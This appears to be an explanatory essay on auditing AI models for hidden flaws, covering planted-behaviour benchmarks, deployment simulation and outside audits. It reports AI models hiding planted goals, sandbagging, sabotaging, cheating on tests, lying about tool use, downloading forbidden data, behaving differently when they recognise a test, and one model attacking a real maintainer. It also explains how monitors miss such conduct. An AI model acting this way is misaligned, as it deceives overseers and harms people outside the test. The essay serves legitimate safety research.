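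More games with people would narrow that range, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit. So in July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play the same game from scratch any number of times.

The investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activations. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each investigator succeeded independently 13% of the time, just four would give a 43% chance of at least one success. So the investigators probably made the same mistakes, or the system lost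 some correct answers when it combined their findings.

A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs it correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Testing for a known behaviour is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. A third agent looked for anything worrying and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

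Anthropic had also used the Marks game while developing the investigator, so the 13% and 42% figures may be too high. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, and an outside auditor of a commercial model usually has neither.

### How AuditBench works

A game with one flaw is weak evidence of which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another withholds information from users who might harm animals.

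The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, told it that it was a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models admitted what they did. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates on test prompts of about 51% for the document-trained models and 9% for the conversation-trained ones. To make the models more secretive, they collected confessions and had another model rewrite them without the admission. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies (supervised fine-tuning) and another to prefer them over the original confessions, using a method called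 KTO. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training against confession give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a judge counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

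Allowing ten guesses is generous because even a successful list can contain nine false leads, and a developer would have to follow up all ten. Since every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, the score also can't measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model without one.

### What the investigator found

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
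| Chat and summaries from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three other ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper model that sets up conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The other three ways of prompting were the same techniques the helper models used, but the investigator had to apply them itself. A helper model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

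The 58.0% success rate comes mainly from the document-trained models. On these, continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO, which leaves about 31% for the conversation-trained models. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour will write similar documents when given text to continue. Natural flaws seldom come with many documents describing them, so 58% is not a realistic expectation for a real audit.

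Having the target write the user's messages resembles generative sampling, with the target serving as the model of the input distribution. This worked very well for the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator tried users from other companies and noticed the favouritism. The investigator found this flaw in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both after supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, because few people would think to mention an employer.

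How the researchers trained a model often mattered more than which tool the investigator used. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark containing only the first group would have made several tools look far more useful than they are on harder targets.

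### Petri and ordinary chat find different flaws

The overall rates suggest that Petri's summaries slightly hurt the investigator, but the effect varied by flaw. The investigator identified one planted behaviour, deferring to users even when they were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. For the animal-welfare behaviour, the summaries reduced the number of successes from 60 to 37.

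An auditor with time for two runs would therefore do better to use a different method for each. If runs are independent and each flaw is equally hard to find in all four versions, two chat runs would find the deference flaw about 46% of the time and the animal-welfare flaw almost always. One run of each kind would find the deference flaw about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare flaw about 97% of the time.

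The overall ranking also depends on which flaws the researchers planted. Without the animal-welfare flaw, the gap between chat and Petri would shrink from 4.6 to about 2 percentage points. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target chances to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Auditors can write better scenarios, but only once they have some suspicion of what to look for.

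### Evidence that the investigator did not use

After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It could still chat, so in principle the summaries should not have made it miss anything. Half of the runs with summaries tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent it was given to. Sometimes the agent never uses the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper. The version without a helper succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained flaws that the version with a helper found reliably.

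At other times the investigator agent sees the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. Recognising that evidence fits a known flaw is much easier than thinking of the flaw. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming and its input and output formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

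A stronger investigator might close much of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it could narrow as agents improve. The helper models may have succeeded partly because Haiku tends to underuse its tools. The benchmark's ranking is therefore a better guide for someone using a small investigator than for someone using one of today's leading models.

### Tools that read a model's internals

AuditBench included five tools that use a model's internal activations. On document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

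Tools that read a model's activations were most useful when they suggested a subject to ask about. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with supervised fine-tuning, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. But two of the helper tools, which need no access to the activations, each succeeded in 15.

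The worst tool was honesty steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push it towards honest answers. It cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because steered models often produced false confessions, which the investigator pursued.

This was apparently a problem with that version of the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version found 83–91% of the flaws in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35–39% for the original. That is about as good as the best helper tool on the same models. For an audit, it matters more whether the redesigned version also works on the conversation-trained models, which are harder.

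### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models trained on invented documents often revealed the planted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the documents tended to present it as surprising. AuditBench addresses this weakness by training its models not to confess. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training for one narrow purpose changes a small, readable part of a network, so a flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave less obvious traces.

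A planted flaw can also be too weak for a fair test, since an inspector can hardly be blamed for missing a behaviour that seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required an AuditBench model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B without the added training. Only 7 of 13 models passed. The 13 models were apparently the smaller Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the Llama models used for the main figures.

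Training can accidentally introduce flaws besides the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their KTO models sometimes continued past their own reply and wrote the user's next message. About 11% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator that reported this behaviour in the original models would have been marked wrong, even though the models did behave that way.

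*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a model with a planted flaw keeps its general abilities and that its text and activations look natural. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often their model showed the target behaviour.

The opposite worry is that a determined adversary can hide a flaw better than ordinary training would. The undetectable backdoors described earlier are the extreme case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team train models directly to underperform, and they acknowledge that this may make the models harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. But their models performed fully when given a password, and they suspect that full performance may be easier to restore in such models than in ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

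### Telling flawed models from harmless ones

Taylor and colleagues also tested for false accusations by mixing sandbagging models with harmless ones. The red team gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The auditors, who relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, ended up suspecting every harmless model. The only one of the five models they judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. They did somewhat better once they could train the models on a correct example, but still misjudged most of them. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

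A game with less secretive models went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to avoid detection, and added two harmless models. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time.

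The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it again by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This strongly supports using adversarial search to choose which transcripts people read, and not relying on its average scores.

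The harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the game harder, but the saboteurs' openness made it easier. Treutlein and colleagues expect the game to be much harder with models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or that behave well whenever they recognise a test.

### Planted errors in research papers

Researchers can also plant errors in a model's work instead of in the model. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves a structured record of every step. A separate audit agent can search these records and answer a scientist's questions about them.

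In the first test, they took 50 claims from a report the system had written about classifying stars, and falsified 25. Some changes inflated a number, and others removed a caveat or invented a check that nobody had done. They made five such sets and scored the audit agent by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of its accusations that were correct and R is the share of false claims it caught. With the records, the best audit agent scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268.

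The second score is weaker than it looks, because half the claims were false and an auditor that called every claim false would score 0.67. But the auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss even though it would often have been the sensible answer without the records.

The even split between true and false claims inflates the first score. If the auditor caught 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of true ones, its F1 here would be 0.965. With the same error rates, in a report where one claim in 20 is false, only about 59% of the claims it flagged would be false.

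The second test measured whether the audit agent helps people. Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper about proteins, after discarding candidates that seemed too obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight reviewers had an hour each. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the research records and the audit agent. Reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors, while those without it found an average of 0.25, or one error among the four.

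The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. Queen and colleagues also barred the comparison group from using any AI tools, so the result doesn't show whether this audit agent and its records are better than an ordinary coding assistant with access to the code. Even with the agent, each reviewer missed about 90% of the planted errors.

They submitted 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. Some of the other 19 may have been real mistakes in the paper, which the scoring could not count. The audit agent exposed at least one serious problem that nobody had planted. While working on the protein task, the research system had violated its instructions by downloading the test data it was supposed to predict. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round of the work, and the researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated everything after it.

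## Evidence from real use and from audits of released models

Planting flaws in a model lets researchers count how many an inspector missed, but it can't show how often natural flaws appear in ordinary use. The most direct evidence of that is the record of users' conversations with a model. Nobody can read all of it, because a popular chatbot has far more conversations in a day than a team could read in years, and most of them are private.

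Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, was an early way around both problems. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. A program groups similar summaries and a model describes each group, so an analyst can browse the groups without opening a conversation. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, even though no single conversation looked like a violation.

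But Clio describes use that has already happened. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no conversations with it to summarise.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's solution is to have the new model reply to conversations that people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure, which OpenAI made public in June 2026.

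The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any that matter to its list. For each behaviour on the list, the team writes instructions for an AI judge and freezes them. The share of replies the judge flags is the forecast. After release, the judge applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

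If X is the new model, Y the old one and c a behaviour, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y),

the rate at which X shows c when it answers messages that people sent to Y. The team hopes that this is close to r_c(X), the rate once people are talking to X itself.

This is random testing, so it has all the limits described earlier. Its advantage is that real users wrote the inputs, which a generative sampler has to approximate and Petri's auditor has to invent. But users may write differently when they talk to the new model, especially if it can do things the old one couldn't. The simulation also covers only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

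Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The study therefore could not have found a failure that occurs only when the model reads an uploaded file, such as a contract.

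### How good the forecasts were

The team tracked 20 behaviours, including harassment, help with crimes, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the team could compare the simulation with one of OpenAI's regular tests, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simplest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common, and the simulation got this right in 12 of the 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

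Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts about extremism drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10, which is a much smaller gap. But the difficult prompts still failed on extremism, since they showed no change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the real rate rose more than fivefold. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right 8 times out of 14 and the difficult prompts 9 times.

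Results on difficult prompts can be misleading because behavior may change differently on them than on everyday requests from one model version to the next. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing less often than GPT-5.2 in real use, but slightly more often on the difficult prompts.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
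|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To judge the forecasts as a whole, the team scored each forecast p against the number K of flagged replies among N:

−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N.

The score is low if the forecast gave the observed number a high probability. The team then scored a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66).

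This result depends on a few behaviours. The simulation's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its combined gain on the other 18 behaviours, which included an excellent forecast for lying about tools. If the team had not tracked fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is useless, but a developer can't yet rely on it to beat the simplest possible guess.

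Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of those 11 cases, compared with 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

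The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts was 0.13 for the first set, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues report all three and warn against treating the last as confirmatory. The improved simulation still needs to be tested on forecasts made entirely before a release.

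OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for the public, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. This is accurate enough for many decisions, such as how many people to assign to a problem. Large errors are more troubling, because a developer who sees an alarming forecast can't tell whether it reflects the model's behavior or a flaw in the simulation.

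### Why the calculator forecast failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their audit later found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the actual release.

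The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of the problem per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, implying that the problem would nearly disappear when in fact it became three times as common.

To find out why forecasts failed, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the users' messages are the same as in real use, any remaining difference has to come from the simulation. Such differences were the main source of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its system for generating replies differed from the one that serves ChatGPT, and has since fixed the difference.

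OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will write. That seems right, but the problem will recur whenever a behaviour depends on a tool that works differently in the test. Replaying a model's own conversations is an easy check that would be worth running on the old model before trusting any forecast about the new one.

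Users' messages are also less stable than the method assumes. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### The rarest failures a simulation can find

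OpenAI has published two figures for the rarest failure the method can detect. Williams and colleagues put it at about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000, while in the shorter account it is one message in 200,000.

The higher threshold applies to discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. The team assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and that its audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Each must therefore be expected to appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations, or once in every 35,000.

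If a behaviour occurs at a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain 3.5 cases on average and have a 97% chance of containing at least one. That may be enough to confirm that a known behaviour still occurs, if a judge is looking for it. It is too few to measure the rate well, and the team doesn't assume that its audit would notice an unfamiliar behaviour that appeared three or four times. A sample of 200,000, the size the team had for each of the older models, would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

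An auditor worried about unknown failures should therefore use the one-in-35,000 figure, but even that assumes the audit catches every failure that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1. An audit that finds the most common problem may still miss one that occurs ten times in 700,000 conversations. In a service with 100 million daily uses, a failure slightly rarer than one in 35,000 would happen almost 3,000 times a day.

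For failures rarer than this, Williams and colleagues suggest methods that make failures more common and then correct for the increase. They warn that no correction will help if the failure depends on an ability the old model lacked, because the old conversations may never call for that ability.

### Simulating agents and using public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat. An agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

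Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' results, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had all of it.

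Petri's add-on Dish also simulates tool results, but it has no copy of the real files to draw on. The 49.5% is impressive, but the same model wrote and judged the simulation, so it may have missed its own mistakes. A newer model might detect an inconsistency that GPT-5.4 can't.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats publicly in return for free use of older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than chance but not by enough to settle a close comparison.

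Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which the judge uses to detect behaviours such as deception. On WildChat, the average error for misaligned behaviours was 3.1 without this reasoning and 2.5 with it, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI has since described a version with five of its models and 19 behaviours, and warns that old public conversations may not trigger the same failures as current ones. Those conversations include little of the work with tools that people now give to agents. Even so, anyone can repeat this rough estimate on any company's models, which makes it a useful check on the companies' own figures.

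### Whether models recognise the tests

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model recognises tests by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

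The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% almost follows from the design, since everything before the last reply in a simulated conversation is real. This is still a considerable strength of the method, because nobody wrote a scenario that could contain the kind of clues Petri's designers had to remove one by one.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team had an AI monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. The monitor found them in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of records from a set of tests for scheming (covert action against the developer's wishes). Nearly all the cases in that set came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, in which 44% of records contained such a statement. The monitor found none in 8 of the other 14 tests. An overall figure for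 "evaluation awareness" therefore depends heavily on which tests it includes.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of the usual fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. For instance, an agent might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and work around a warning it would otherwise have respected.

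Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in a test did not significantly change their results. Telling them what the test measured improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose for the test made their results substantially worse. This suggests that auditors should check what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it has noticed that it is being tested.

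A small experiment with a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This experiment may be compatible with the earlier one, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the purpose of the test. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

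Counting models' statements about being tested may also become less useful. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected tests less often, or it may have written about them less often when it did. OpenAI has seen reasoning about the model's own situation increase during the training of o3 and later models, so the first explanation is not clearly more likely.

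OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's current methods, which include fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and adversarial auditing. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. This is a reason to use several methods, as long as they don't all give the model the same clues that it is being tested.

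### Learning from an incident and from a risk report

Some audits start from a failure that has already happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

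*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) replayed the scenario with particular facts changed. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. This counts against the natural explanation that the model attacked because it believed everything in the test was make-believe. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about attacking such a person, it often answered that this would be harmful.

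Changing one fact at a time, as in Anthropic's follow-up to the Petri pilot, helps to rule out explanations. The result is still uncertain, because the model may not have believed what it was told about the target. Also, if a model's opinion and conduct disagree this badly, an auditor can't learn much about its conduct by asking its opinion.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The replay alone can't show whether the improvement is real or limited to tests. Comparing the attack rate in runs with and without such statements would help, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

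METR's October 2026 review assessed Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

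METR was not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is damaging because, as with planted flaws, a clean result is reassuring only if the method would probably have caught the problem. An argument based on limited capability also stops holding once a more capable model arrives, and the developer then needs the evidence about alignment that METR found lacking.

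Some of METR's doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the published examples would have formed a more favourable view, even if they were all accurate.

OpenAI's monitors also had trouble, mostly missing quiet underperformance by GPT-6 Astra. Like the sabotaged research projects described earlier, this underperformance looks much like ordinary incompetence. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their judges, which often rely on a model's reasoning to detect deception. If future models reason less openly, the rate of misbehaviour measured by these judges could fall while the real rate rises.

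### What outside auditors can see

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer provides. Casper and others (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access, white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the model such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Casper and others argue that black-box access can reveal a failure but is much less useful for explaining why it happens or predicting where else it will occur. White-box access lets auditors run stronger adversarial searches, inspect the model's internals, and train it further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Training data and documents can help auditors trace a problem to its source.

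The experiments with planted flaws qualify this argument somewhat. In AuditBench, tools that read activations gave the investigator little help when the models had learned not to confess, while access to the training data was important in the earlier auditing game. Developers are most reluctant to share weights because they fear theft, but data and internal test results may sometimes be more useful to an auditor. For deployment simulation, a sample of recent conversations would be the most useful thing to share, but sharing it raises privacy problems that sharing weights does not.

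The timing of an audit also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also arise while a company is using a model internally, and depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo proposes placing auditors inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers to do that work, but the point about timing still holds.

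In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

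Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of auditors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The auditors get models, data and records selected for each assessment. This restriction matters most for unexpected failures, because an auditor has to know roughly what to look for before asking for the relevant records.

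The terms for publication are more encouraging. According to a statement from Apollo quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers can therefore learn where evidence is missing, which readers of Anthropic's public risk report could not have learned from its examples.

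### What to report about each example

Audit reports usually print a few striking transcripts. Readers can't tell from the transcripts alone whether they are typical, though they tend to assume so. Auditors should therefore state how they found each example, which distribution it came from, how many attempts it took, and who judged it.

How an auditor found a failure example determines whether it shows that the failure is possible or that it is common. If the auditor found the example by accident, as in the Mythos 5 case, the report should describe the conditions at the time, including which safeguards were off.

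A report should describe the distribution it sampled from in more detail than a label such as "real conversations" gives. OpenAI's sample contains no attachments and no enterprise customers, so the rates could be quite different for a law firm that uploads documents all day. For invented scenarios, the report should name the model that wrote them and include the instructions it was given, since using a different model can change the results.

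The number of attempts has to include those that failed to produce the behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The resulting transcript looks the same as one from a model that misbehaves every time. Repeating the exact scenario, say 100 times, and reporting how often the behaviour recurs would take little extra work and would let readers distinguish the two cases, though it would not show how often users create that scenario.

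The verdict on an example can depend on who judges it and what material they see. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones in that account, so the grader was right. A person who read only the model's explanation would have overruled it. A report should therefore state whether the judge saw the final answer, the reasoning or the files, and how often people who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with them.

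A complete entry for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 could be short. The behaviour occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, based on a random sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. The conversations took place between 12 and 26 March 2026, had no attachments, and came from users who share their data. A GPT-5 judge with access to the model's reasoning labelled one reply per conversation. With these details, a reader who doubts the rate can see what to question, such as how often the judge is wrong.

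Auditors can't always publish an example, since it may contain private data or instructions for an attack. They can nearly always publish these facts about it, along with the number of examples they withheld and whether those were worse than the published ones.
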